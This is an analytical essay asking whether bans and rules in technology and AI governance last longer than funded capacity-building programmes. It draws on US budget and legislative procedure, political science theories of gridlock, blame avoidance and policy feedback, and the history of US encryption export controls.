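# Do restrictions outlast capacity-building in technology governance?

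## The two kinds of provision and what it means for them to last

Technology governance consists of the laws, regulations, executive orders and company promises that shape how people build and use a technology. Most of these documents combine restrictions with capacity-building. A single statute on artificial intelligence may forbid one use, require tests before another, and set up scholarships for the engineers who will run the tests. People disagree about whether the prohibitions in such a package outlast the scholarships. The question has practical importance for anyone drafting an AI safety framework, which is a law or published company policy that says how to test for dangerous AI capabilities and what to do about them. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "restriction" and "lasting".

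A restrictive provision forbids, limits or conditions what someone may do, and whoever must comply bears most of the burden. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for instance, forbids certain systems that score people on their social behaviour, which burdens the firms and authorities that would have liked to use them. A capacity-building provision creates or pays for skills, staff, research, equipment or testing ability. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the US Congress backed fellowships, traineeships and scholarships in listed technologies, including AI, naming sums that rise from $350 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026).

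The distinction is older than AI policy. Schneider and Ingram (1990), in *Behavioral Assumptions of Policy Tools*, separated authority tools, which permit, prohibit or require something, from capacity tools, which supply information, training and resources. Capacity tools are based on the assumption that people are willing to do what a policy calls for but lack the knowledge or the means. Authority tools are based on the assumption that people will mostly do as the law directs, though legislators usually attach penalties in case they don't. The article also lists three other categories (incentives, symbolic appeals and learning), so a division into two is a simplification. A fine attached to a ban can be counted as part of the ban, but a tax credit that rewards firms for changing their habits fits neither kind very well.

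Schneider and Ingram also suggest breaking a policy into small units and classifying each one, though they allow that even a single sentence may serve two purposes. Small units make sense here too, because the question of whether "the AI Act" lasts has no clear answer if only half of it survives.

Evaluation mandates, which require AI systems to be tested, are the hardest provisions to classify. A rule that "every advanced model must pass a safety test before release" doesn't specify who does the testing. If developers must test their own models or submit them to an examiner, the provision is restrictive. If the legislature pays a public body to do the testing, as Britain did when it set up a state institute for the purpose in 2023, the provision is capacity-building. A law that obliges firms to hand over their models and pays civil servants to examine them contains one provision of each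 kind, and one may outlast the other. A legislature can also order a public body to test models without giving it the means to do so. This is an unfunded mandate, a legal duty placed on a government, agency or firm without the money to carry it out. Most duties on firms are unfunded in this sense, but the lack of money is a bigger problem when the body under the duty has no revenue of its own.

### Who pays, and what happens if nobody acts

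Most provisions can be sorted by whether the public budget or the regulated party pays for them, and by whether they continue or stop if nobody in authority acts.

| | Continues if nobody acts | Lapses if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulated party pays** | A ban on an AI use; a testing duty on firms | The same ban or duty with an end date |
| **Public budget pays** | A benefit with permanent funding | A training grant; a public testing institute |

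The ban and the firms' testing duty are in the top left because a law without an end date stays in force. The training grant is in the bottom right because in the United States its money normally comes from annual spending acts. The institute is harder to place because the law that creates it may have no end date while its budget does. It belongs in the bottom right only if we accept that an institute that can't pay salaries isn't testing anything.

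Capacity-building provisions can also be permanent, and restrictions can also expire. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process* notes that programmes with direct spending, whose money does not depend on annual spending laws, are typically permanent, though some large ones such as food assistance need periodic renewal. A legislature can attach a sunset clause to a restriction, which ends it on a set date unless someone renews it. The Congressional Research Service has catalogued expiring provisions in US health law, which include moratoria on particular activities as well as pilot programmes and the collection of fees. A limitation rider, a clause in an annual spending law that forbids using the money for a named purpose, lapses with that law unless Congress repeats it.

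The restrictions people usually have in mind are in the top left, and the programmes are in the bottom right. The two groups differ both in who pays and in whether they lapse without renewal. If bans outlived grants, comparing these corners would not show which difference was responsible. Comparing a ban that needs renewal with a grant that needs renewal would be a much fairer test.

### How each instrument begins and ends

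A US statute needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. Repealing it takes another statute. Courts and auditors are reluctant to find that Congress has repealed something by accident: Saturno (2023), in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, sets out the working principle that Congress should repeal directly and explicitly, and that readers should reconcile two statutes wherever they can. An EU law such as the AI Act likewise needs a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' ministers, and so does an amendment to it. (Confusingly, the EU calls this kind of law a "regulation".)

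In the United States, a regulation is a rule that an agency writes under power delegated by Congress. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, typically for at least 30 days, responds to them, and publishes a final rule that generally takes effect at least 30 days later. A White House office reviews significant rules before publication. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* describes these steps. Agencies must generally "use the same procedures" to repeal a rule as to issue it, according to a Supreme Court opinion quoted in Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025). Postponing a published rule usually requires the full procedure too. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) explains that courts treat delay as a form of repeal, and that an agency changing course must give good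 reasons, address its own earlier factual findings and consider the people who relied on the old rule. Congress can overturn a rule more quickly through a fast-track resolution.

The Congressional Research Service notes that matters relating to grants, loans, benefits and contracts are exempt from the notice-and-comment procedure. An agency may therefore be able to rewrite a training grant through a simpler process than it would need to rewrite a safety rule, though the exemption alone doesn't show how often agencies do this.

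An executive order needs little more than a president's signature and a source of power, either the Constitution or a delegation from Congress. By custom the budget office and the Justice Department review a draft, but Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, notes that presidents have skipped these steps without legal consequence. A later president can generally revoke an order. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) explains that Congress can also undo an order that rests on delegated power, but has less power over one that rests on the president's own constitutional powers. President Truman's desegregation of the armed forces was an order of the second kind. An order stays in force unless it is undone. Wilhelm, an analyst at the same research service, quotes a counsellor to President George W. Bush on an order that "future presidents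 have to repeal or live with".

A voluntary pledge is the least binding instrument. The company that publishes it can rewrite it without any public procedure, unless a contract or statute has made the promise an obligation. The new text can replace the old at the same web address, so outsiders may notice the change only if one of them kept a copy. The company also bears the cost of both restrictive pledges, such as a promise not to release a model above some level of risk, and capacity-building pledges, such as a promise to spend money on safety research, so who pays does not distinguish the two.

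### Authorisation and appropriation

In the United States, Congress funds a programme in two steps. An authorisation is a law that permits the programme and may name a sum for it, without providing the money. An appropriation is a separate law, normally annual, that provides the money. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of authorisation. Enabling legislation creates an agency or programme and sets out how it operates. An authorisation of appropriations indicates to the spending committees how much money lawmakers had in mind, either as a figure or as "such sums as may be necessary".

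Congress can appropriate far less than it authorises. For fiscal year 2025 it had authorised $16.7 billion for the National Science Foundation, which runs the AI fellowships, but it appropriated $9.06 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Even an appropriation does not guarantee the money. The president cancelled $234 million of that sum, meant for research facilities, on the ground that Congress had wrongly labelled it emergency spending.

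Programmes can also keep receiving money after their authorisations expire, so a passed expiry date is poor evidence that a programme has ended. The requirement to authorise before appropriating comes from House and Senate rules, which Congress may waive. Saturno explains that if Congress appropriates money for a programme whose authorisation has expired, the agency may lawfully spend it. Congress does this routinely. The Congressional Budget Office counted 1,447 authorisations of appropriations that had expired before fiscal year 2026 began, and linked 512 of them to $494 billion of that year's appropriations. It identified no money for the rest, which does not prove there was none, because the wording of a spending act often does not match that of the authorisation. In the office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024*, 49% of the expired authorisations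 had run out at least a decade earlier, the oldest in 1980.

Expiry dates have not always been common. Saturno cites 1965 testimony in which the government's budget director estimated that 95% of programmes, excluding one-off projects, had long-term or indefinite authorisation at the end of the Second World War. Twenty years later, about a third of the budget depended on authorising laws that Congress had to renew every year. Legislators choose whether a programme lapses by default, and their usual choice has changed over time.

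### Four ways of lasting

A provision can last in at least four senses. It can remain in legal force, keep its funding, continue to be staffed or enforced, or continue to have its intended effect.

A statute can keep its legal force while losing its funding, staff and effect. Suppose a statute requires AI developers to test new models for their ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and requires an agency to check the results. Ten years later nobody has repealed it, so it is still in force, but Congress stopped funding the checks in the fourth year. The agency still has its duty, because statutory obligations survive a mere failure to appropriate, Saturno writes, even if the agency cannot meet them, and it generally may not move money from another purpose to cover the shortfall. The specialists then leave for other jobs, and nobody reads the reports that developers send in. Meanwhile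 the test, which suited the models of the first year, no longer distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones. This last failure is a case of drift, in which a rule loses its effect through changed circumstances or weak enforcement while its text stays the same.

The answer can be equally mixed for real programmes. In August 2022 Congress wrote into law an initiative called INCLUDES, which aims to bring under-represented groups into science and engineering. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration requested no money for fiscal year 2026 for INCLUDES or for most of the National Science Foundation's other programmes with that aim, and the agency had reportedly lost a third of its staff between January and July 2025. But the law had not changed, and the request did not bind Congress, which later passed its own full-year appropriations for the agency, as the Congressional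 Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* records. Anyone asking in the autumn of 2025 whether the initiative had survived would have needed to know about its funding and the agency's staffing as well as its legal status.

A provision can meet one of the four measures without meeting the ones before it. A scholarship scheme can close while its graduates go on working for thirty years. A firm may keep running a safety test after it is no longer required to, because its engineers find the test useful. The effect may long outlast the provision, especially with capacity-building.

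Both kinds of provision must therefore be measured in the same way. A researcher who looks for restrictions in the statute book and programmes in the budget will probably conclude that restrictions last longer, largely because the two measures differ.

### The hazard rate

Even with one measure, counting survivors can mislead, because provisions differ in age. The usual remedy is to use the hazard rate, which is the chance that a provision ends in a particular year if it has survived until then. If the hazard rate is a constant *h*, the share of provisions still alive after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. At 1% a year, about 82% are left after 20 years (0.99^20), compared with about 36% at 5% a year.

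Suppose bans and grants have the same hazard, 1% a year, but the grants in a sample are 50 years old and the bans only 5. About 61% of the grants will have survived, compared with 95% of the bans. A simple count would make the bans look much more durable, even though they differ from the grants only in age.

Hazards are seldom constant, though. A provision with a five-year sunset clause may face almost no risk of ending for four years and then a 41% chance of ending in the fifth. About 59% of such provisions survive all five years, the same share as under a steady 10% annual hazard. A study of only the first four years would find that sunset provisions almost never end.

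The hazard can also change as a provision ages. One of the main explanations is policy feedback, in which a policy, once running, creates supporters or opponents who affect its survival. The hazard should fall over time if supporters accumulate and rise if opponents do. But a group's hazard can also fall without any feedback, because the fragile provisions tend to disappear first. Suppose half the provisions in a group are fragile, with a hazard of 20% a year, and half are robust, with a hazard of 1%. The group loses 10.5% of its members in the first year. After ten years, most of the fragile provisions have gone and the group's hazard is about 3%, although no single provision has become safer.

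## The case that rules and bans last longer

Five mechanisms might make restrictions last longer than programmes. Most of them come from work on other questions, such as why Congress passes so few major laws or why European officials write so many rules. Applying these arguments to how long a ban or a grant lasts requires a further inference, which is often the weak part of the argument.

### Laws stay and budgets run out

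The simplest argument is that a ban without an end date stays in force by default until its opponents win a vote to repeal it, while supporters of a programme on annual funding must win a vote every year to keep it going.

Suppose a ban has a 2% chance of repeal each year, and a programme has a 95% chance of renewal at each annual vote. About 82% of such bans would survive ten years (0.98^10), compared with about 60% of the programmes (0.95^10).

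These rates are invented, and the result depends on them. If programmes had a 98% chance of renewal, the two groups would survive equally well. The argument therefore needs a reason why Congress would drop programmes more often than it repeals bans, when the same legislators decide both. The usual reason is that when legislators disagree or run out of time, a programme can lapse while a ban stays in force.

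The calculation also assumes that votes are independent and that every programme has the same odds every year. In practice, a programme that won easily last year will probably win easily this year, so a 95% renewal rate in one year is a poor guide to how many programmes will last ten. Suppose 90% of programmes are popular, with a 99% chance of renewal each year, and the other 10% have only a 59% chance. The average in the first year is still 95%. After ten years almost all the unpopular programmes have gone, but about 81% of the whole group survives, nearly the same as for the bans. Variation among the bans would raise their figure too.

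Congress also funds many programmes in a single act. If one vote each year decided whether to renew fifty programmes together, the expected survival rate after ten years would still be 60%, but either all fifty would survive or none would. A researcher who followed them would have closer to one observation than fifty. Changes in the odds over time make less difference to the total. If the chance of renewal were 99% in eight quiet years and 80% in two hostile ones, about 59% would survive, with most of the losses in the two hostile years.

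The best objection is that Congress often continues last year's funding when it can't agree on a new budget. President Trump signed a temporary spending law of this kind on 2 September 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Trump signs bill funding the government through December*). It runs to 11 December and funds agencies at the previous year's rate, so existing programmes carry on (Nonprofit Brief, 2026, *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants*). In practice, then, an established programme survives by default, but this default is weaker than a ban's because Congress still has to pass the temporary law and the president still has to sign it. The law also bars new programmes from starting unless it makes an exception, so an AI testing office that Congress had authorised in the spring might be unable to open.

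If defaults explain the difference in survival, the difference should disappear when the defaults are the same. Bans with sunset clauses should lapse about as often as grants that need renewal, and programmes with permanent funding should last about as long as permanent bans.

### The gridlock interval

Defaults matter more when it is hard to pass anything. In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), Krehbiel argued that gridlock is normal in US lawmaking even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. A bare majority is usually not enough, because senators can filibuster a bill, which means refusing to end debate so that it can't be voted on, and the president can veto it. Ending a filibuster normally takes 60 of the 100 senators, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and two-thirds of the House. The decisive legislators, whom Krehbiel calls pivots, are the ones whose votes would reach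 these thresholds.

The Senate that meets in January 2027 will have 56 members on the Democratic side, facing a Republican president. They would need four Republicans to end a filibuster and 11 to override a veto, as Stevenson (2026) explains in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*

To see how gridlock protects a law, imagine the 100 senators in a line, from senator 1, who wants the strictest rules on AI, to senator 100, who wants the loosest. Every possible policy also has a position on this line, and each senator votes for whichever of two policies is closer to their own position. The president is near the loose end. The existing law, which requires developers to test their models, is at position 50.

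A bill to loosen the law to position 60 wins 45 votes, from senators 56 to 100. A bill that loosens it only to position 51 wins 50 votes, ten short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. Tightening the law is harder because the president would veto the bill, so it would need 67 votes. A bill to move the law to position 49 wins only 49. The law therefore stays where it is, although half the Senate wants it looser and nearly half wants it stricter.

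Senator 41 must agree to any loosening, because senators 41 to 100 make up the necessary 60. Senator 67 must agree to any tightening. No bill can change a policy that sits anywhere from position 41 to position 67, a range called the gridlock interval. A very strict law at position 20 would be outside this range, so 60 senators could agree to loosen it.

An election can move the interval and leave some existing laws outside it. According to notes on Krehbiel's book at adambrown.info, this produces a brief burst of change under a new president, after which fewer and fewer policies can move. On this account, the restrictions most at risk are those the current Congress would consider extreme. Repeals should cluster soon after a change of control and should usually have votes from both parties.

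The interval protects existing law, including a benefit with permanent funding, but it also blocks new protections. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture uses the example of family leave. The median legislator wanted a change, but the president would have vetoed it, and the legislator whose vote was needed to override the veto preferred the existing policy. People who want a new AI testing law may face the same obstacle.

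The best reason to think that gridlock favours restrictions in particular is probably the Senate's budget reconciliation procedure. Reconciliation bills, which deal with spending and taxes, can pass with 51 votes, as Mesa (2026) notes in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*. A majority party with a willing president could use one to cut some kinds of spending. Strict limits on the contents of these bills make them much harder to use against a ban that has little effect on the budget.

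The filibuster is less secure than a statute, since 51 senators can weaken or end it by setting a new precedent. Mesa reports that the 60-vote rule remains in place for the new Congress, after a challenger who wanted to abolish it failed to become the Democrats' leader. Without the rule, the gridlock interval in the example would shrink to roughly 50 to 67, and a law at position 45 would lose its protection.

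### The Congressional Review Act

Agency regulations lack some of this protection. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a rule by passing a resolution with a simple majority in each house and the president's signature. A member must introduce the resolution within 60 working days after the agency submits the rule to Congress, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). Courts may not review the cancellation, and the agency may not issue another rule "in substantially the same form", according to Hart-Curran's *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026).

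Senators can't filibuster a resolution to repeal a rule under the Congressional Review Act, but the president can still veto it. The Act is therefore most useful just after the presidency changes party, when a new majority and a new president both dislike the last rules of the old administration. At other times it often fails, and Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* lists 17 resolutions that presidents vetoed.

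For two decades Congress hardly used the Act. President George W. Bush signed one resolution, in 2001, against a workplace ergonomics rule. Trump signed 16 in his first term, Biden signed three, and Trump signed another 22 in 2025 alone (Brugger, 2026, *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law*). Repeal can also be fast. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that opposed the repeals, examined 15 rules that Congress cancelled early in Trump's first term. Agencies had taken between one and more than seven years to write them, and Congress cancelled them in an average of 48 days. It cancelled an internet privacy rule in 12 days.

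The 60-day limit used to protect older rules, but Congress has found ways around it. Agencies don't usually submit guidance documents or land orders to Congress, so the period for challenging them doesn't begin. If the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, later classes such a document as a rule, the period begins then. The GW Regulatory Studies Center reports that in April 2026 both houses voted to cancel a mining moratorium that had covered a Minnesota forest for more than three years. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) recounts that Congress had cancelled three waivers the year before that let California set its own vehicle emissions standards. It did so although the audit office and the Senate parliamentarian had concluded that the waivers weren't rules.

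An administration can also repeal a regulation through ordinary rulemaking, without Congress's approval. Senator Whitehouse tried to use the Act to reverse the Trump administration's repeal of a mercury rule, but the Senate let the repeal stand (Davidson 2026, *Senate upholds Trump's mercury rule repeal*).

A cancellation under the Act may be harder to undo than the original rule was, because the Act prohibits similar rules, but how much harder is unsettled. In August 2026, a full federal appeals court agreed to reconsider a panel's broad reading of that prohibition (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court to reconsider key Congressional Review Act prohibition*).

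If restrictions last because repealing them takes a large coalition, then restrictions in statutes should outlast those in regulations. The risk that a regulation is repealed should also rise sharply when a new president and a sympathetic Congress take office together.

### Costs outside the budget

A government that wants to save money has little to gain from repealing a ban. Majone (1994) makes this argument in *The rise of the regulatory state in Europe* to explain why the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, kept producing regulations on a budget of less than 1.3% of its economic output. Farming, regional aid and a few other programmes took more than 80% of that budget. Tax revenue limits spending on programmes but hardly limits regulation, because the firms and individuals who comply bear most of the cost. National governments also paid to enforce the Community's rules.

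Environmental policy was Majone's main example. The Community's founding treaty didn't mention the environment, yet the European Commission introduced almost 200 environmental measures between 1967 and 1987. The annual number rose from one in 1969 to 24 in 1985, through repeated budget crises. His later article, *From the Positive to the Regulatory State* (1997), describes a wider change since the late 1970s, as European governments increasingly replaced taxing and spending with rules.

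Majone was explaining why officials make rules, but his argument can be extended to suggest why rules survive. Suppose a training scheme costs the government $200 million a year, while a ban costs firms $200 million and the government $2 million for enforcement. A finance minister who needs to cut spending would save a hundred times as much by closing the scheme as by lifting the ban.

But costs that don't appear in the budget still fall on someone. If ten firms share the cost of the ban, each loses $20 million a year and has a strong reason to lobby against it. The training scheme costs the same in total, but if 100 million taxpayers share it, each loses $2 a year and has little reason to campaign against it. Keeping the cost off the budget may protect a ban from the finance ministry while giving it more determined opponents. Which effect is larger probably depends on the number of firms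 and how well they organise.

Governments can also count compliance costs and cap them through a regulatory budget, which Majone himself suggested as a way to control regulators. A 1980 article in the Cato Institute's online archive proposed an early version in which Congress would limit the costs each agency could impose on firms in a year. Broughel (2023) cites later schemes in Canada and Britain. In his first term, Trump ordered agencies to remove two rules for each new one and to add no net regulatory cost. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *What Do the Midterms Mean for Regulatory Reform?* warned that a later president could easily overturn these orders. Under a cap, an agency that wants a new rule has a reason to look for an old one to repeal.

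If the off-budget argument is right, budget cuts should end programmes but not bans. Restrictions that are expensive for public bodies to obey should not last as long as restrictions on private firms, and existing rules should end sooner where a regulatory budget is in force.

### Blame for lifting a protection

Weaver, in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. On this view, lifting a ban on a dangerous use of a technology seems to carry more political risk than reward. If nothing goes wrong, some firms save money and few voters notice, but after a disaster everyone can look up who voted for repeal.

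Experiments by Munis and Ashton support the premise about voters. Participants needed less information to reach a judgement when it was negative than when it was positive, and they were quicker to punish politicians for bad behaviour than to reward them for good behaviour. The bias was generally stronger against politicians of the other party, so legislators whose voters mostly share their party may have less to fear.

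Congress shows signs of the same caution. According to Brugger, Representative Kevin Hern, who chairs the House Republican Policy Committee, told reporters in early 2026 that colleagues in close races might hesitate to cancel Biden-era measures that were popular at home. But Congress had cancelled 22 measures the year before, so fear of blame may delay some repeals without preventing them.

The main difficulty with Weaver's argument is that closing a programme also imposes losses. A laboratory that loses its grant knows what it has lost. The argument favours bans over programmes only if voters blame politicians more for a disaster than for a closure, or if the people who lose from a closure are hard to identify. The second condition seems plausible for training. When a scheme stops admitting students, the people who would have enrolled three years later don't know that they have lost a place.

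A politician who fears blame can also weaken a ban without repealing it. Weaver's list of strategies includes keeping awkward matters off the agenda and "passing the buck". A minister could leave a ban in law while an agency quietly inspects less often, which is a form of drift. Weaver's later paper, *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013), argues that politics dominated by negative messages tends to end in stalemate, which again helps provisions that continue by default.

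If fear of blame helps keep bans in place, the bans that last longest should be those whose repeal could cause harm that voters would notice and trace to the repeal. Formal repeals should be rarer shortly before elections, and governments should stop enforcing unpopular bans more often than they repeal them.

### Firms that have already paid

Some firms that have to obey a rule may come to prefer it, even though they are its most obvious opponents. The economist George Stigler argued, in Majone's summary, that an industry acquires regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. This would explain why governments limited entry into naturally competitive businesses such as trucking and airlines.

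Companies can also come to defend a rule they never wanted. Suppose a new rule requires every AI developer to build a testing laboratory for $50 million and spend $5 million a year running it. Before the rule takes effect, a developer can avoid both costs by defeating it. Once the laboratory exists, repeal would save the developer only the $5 million a year and would let new competitors enter without spending the $50 million. A developer that gains more than $5 million a year from keeping them out should defend the rule.

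Some industries have in fact changed sides, though their motives were a little different. Majone describes how American carmakers successfully opposed federal emissions standards in the early 1960s, then in mid-1965 agreed to support them if they overrode any state standards stricter than California's. In Britain, the Chemical Industries Association accepted a European directive on dangerous substances but opposed a plan to go further at home, because it would have burdened British firms more than their competitors.

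These firms wanted uniform rules, with a limit on how strict they could be. Such support may preserve a rule but weaken it. It can also fail to preserve the rule at all. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, although both were standard examples of industries that benefited from regulation. And when most compliance costs recur every year, even an established firm may gain more from repeal than it loses to new competitors.

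Legislators generally can't make a statute unrepealable, but they can deliberately give people a reason to protect it. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, call this strategy functional entrenchment. One of their examples is a system of tradeable emissions permits. A firm that has bought permits would lose a valuable asset if Congress abolished the limits on pollution.

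If this mechanism is right, rules with high initial costs and low running costs should last longest, and large firms should become less hostile to a rule after they have paid to comply. The mechanism also applies beyond restrictions. Levinson and Sachs also cite Social Security, the US public pension scheme, which has no special legal protection against repeal but has created many people who will defend it.

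## The case that funded programmes last longer

Social Security has many defenders because the people who receive its benefits want to keep them. This is an example of policy feedback, in which a policy creates its own political support. If such feedback is strong enough, spending money on people may protect a programme better than a ban is protected by staying in force until someone repeals it.

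*When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) describes two main ways that policies feed back into politics. They give people resources and incentives, and they provide information and cues that affect how people interpret politics. A pension gives retired people something to lose, and may also persuade them that the government regards them as deserving. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013) cites Andrea Campbell's research showing that Social Security helped make older Americans the country's most politically active age group, and Suzanne Mettler's finding that the G.I. Bill made veterans more active citizens. The G.I. Bill is the closer parallel to an AI fellowship because it paid for education.

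Staff and suppliers can defend a programme too. During the Second World War, when few Americans drew Social Security pensions, the officials who ran the scheme protected it from cuts. Medicaid, the US health scheme for people on low incomes, serves patients with little political influence, but hospitals, insurers and state governors have come to depend on its money. The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health reform, expanded Medicaid. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that Medicaid then helped save the act.

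An AI training scheme could attract similar allies among its fellows, its administrators and the universities that receive the fees. With a ban, an enforcement agency may receive funding, but nobody else does.

### Wilson's table of costs and benefits

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Small groups with large stakes have more reason to organise, as with the ten firms and the 100 million taxpayers in the earlier example. Coglianese notes that firms can also give candidates money. The table below takes its traditional examples from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* and adds four AI policies.

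| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| **A few bear the costs** | Interest-group politics: telecommunications | Entrepreneurial politics: closing tax loopholes; limits on AI developers; chip export controls |
| **Costs spread widely** | Client politics: works on rivers and harbours; AI training grants | Majoritarian politics: welfare increases; public model testing |

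"Entrepreneurial" refers to the politician or campaigner who has to rouse a public that wouldn't organise by itself.

Gustavsson (1980) points out in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* that Wilson was classifying changes in policy, so a repeal is classified separately from the policy it ends. Passing a limit on AI developers imposes costs on a few firms for the benefit of everyone. Repealing it benefits those few firms and spreads the added risk across everyone, which makes repeal a case of client politics, usually the easiest kind to win. Closing a training grant is harder because it hurts a few universities badly and saves each taxpayer almost nothing. On this reasoning, limits on developers should be harder to pass than training grants, but easier to weaken once in place.

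The main reason to call training grants client politics is that universities have an interest in keeping them. Fellows leave after a few years and no longer need the scheme, but a university that receives $5 million a year would lose that income if the grant ended. Employers also benefit, but they can hire the graduates whether or not they lobbied for the grant.

Public model testing costs each taxpayer very little, and everybody benefits from a lower chance of a serious accident, which is its main purpose. Developers may gain something from free expert advice. If the law also requires them to hand over their models, that burden falls on them alone, and the requirement counts as a restriction on developers.

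Those limits fall on the few companies that can afford to train the most advanced models. Environmental rules are the standard comparison. Melnick describes people who want clean air as a large, disorganised group, each with a little to gain, while the costs of regulation tend to fall heavily on relatively few companies. Some AI limits would have better organised supporters. A ban on cloning actors' voices, for example, would benefit actors' unions, so it would belong under interest-group politics.

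Chip export controls are the hardest to classify. A handful of chip companies lose sales, and the intended benefit, national security, is widely shared. But domestic AI developers may gain if their foreign competitors can't buy the best chips. If those developers organised to defend the controls, the politics of export controls would also become a contest between interest groups.

Wilson didn't regard the table as a complete theory. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, quotes his remark that a single explanation of regulatory politics is about as helpful as one "of politics generally, or of disease". DeLong also reports an objection from the law professor Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. This is often true of AI. A limit on models that can design pathogens would cost a developer little if nobody wanted to buy that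 ability, but a lot if the same ability made the model useful for drug research.

### Patashnik on reforms that come undone

Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows six reforms after they became law. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) describes the book's subject as measures passed for the general public without powerful interest groups behind them. Most limits on AI developers would fit that description.

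Patashnik's explanation is that the fight over a law continues after the vote. The majority that passed it eventually loses power and ordinary citizens lose interest, while the groups that opposed it can regroup and try again. In the Niskanen Center interview, he says it is a warning sign when a policy spreads its benefits widely but imposes large short-term losses on particular groups. Reforms last longer when people or firms make investments that depend on them, and when the reforms break up the institutions that opponents would use to reverse them.

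Two reforms, one that eroded and one that lasted, illustrate the last point. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many tax loopholes but did not change how Congress passes tax bills. Lobbyists returned, and even President George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the Act passed, pushed for new corporate loopholes. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also set an end date for the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had shielded them from competition. Airlines then reorganised, merged or went out of business, and no agency was left to run the old system.

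These cases support the claim about concentrated costs better than the claim that programmes outlast restrictions. Airline deregulation abolished restrictions, so its survival is little evidence that rules last. Patashnik and Zelizer also count the Clean Air Act, which restricts polluters to benefit the public, among the reforms that became self-reinforcing.

The Affordable Care Act's ban on charging people more for insurance because they were already ill has lasted, but its requirement that individuals buy insurance and its tax on expensive health plans have not. Patashnik notes that the public liked the ban and disliked the requirement from the start. Both were restrictions, but the ban had beneficiaries who knew what they stood to lose.

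Organised opponents can also weaken a law without repealing it. After the financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which left regulators to write most of the detailed rules for banks. In the first quarter of 2011 alone, 488 companies, trade associations and other groups reported lobbying on it. By September 2013, the agencies had missed 61% of the 280 rule-writing deadlines that had passed. Patashnik and Zelizer argue that the financial industry didn't want full repeal, which would have created uncertainty, and preferred a diluted law that still gave it political cover. The missed deadlines are better evidence of delay than of permanent failure, since agencies can still issue rules late.

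### The relaxation of US encryption controls

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It was almost entirely a military technology in the early Cold War, and the US government classed it as a munition. Exporters needed an individual licence for each sale, naming the customer.

These controls cost American companies little while they had few foreign customers. By the 1990s, the typical US computer company made more than half its sales abroad, according to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005). The controls now imposed large costs on a rich and well-organised industry. They also held back security inside the United States, because making separate products for home and abroad was expensive.

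Much of the argument was about key length. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, so a 56-bit key is about 65,000 (2^16) times harder to break than a 40-bit key. In 1992 the National Security Agency, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on faster approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month.

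In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt phone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys. According to New America's *Doomed to Repeat History?* (2015), 26 large computer companies, including Apple and IBM, criticised the proposal through their trade association, privacy groups gathered more than 50,000 signatures on a petition against it, and only two of 320 public comments supported the plan. When the chip failed, the administration offered to relax export controls for companies that built a similar form of access into their software.

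The government then gave way in stages, which the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001) sets out:

- In October 1996 it moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and allowed exports with 56-bit keys, provided the manufacturer promised to develop a way of recovering the keys within two years.
- In May 1997 it eased the rules for products designed for financial transactions.
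- In 1998 it dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products and extended favourable treatment to insurers, health companies and online merchants.
- In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review. The new regulations followed on 14 January 2000.
- In October 2000 it loosened the rules further for 23 countries, including the members of the European Union.

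The administration relaxed the controls without Congress repealing the underlying statutes. Five House committees had approved versions of a bill to loosen the controls, though two of them had made it much stricter, and its supporters had earlier fallen well short of the votes to override a promised veto. Diffie and Landau think the administration gave in partly to avoid a new law that would have reduced its control. Because the executive could relax the restriction alone, the difficulty of repealing a statute did little to protect it.

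It is harder to say how much of this the industry caused. Diffie and Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, which had joined the protests against the Clipper Chip, but they give several other causes. The internet created demand for encryption, and programmers abroad could add it to freely shared American software. A graduate student had won two court rulings that the controls violated free speech, and the armed forces wanted to buy secure commercial products instead of custom ones. Lobbying probably affected the timing and terms of the change, but the controls might well have weakened without it.

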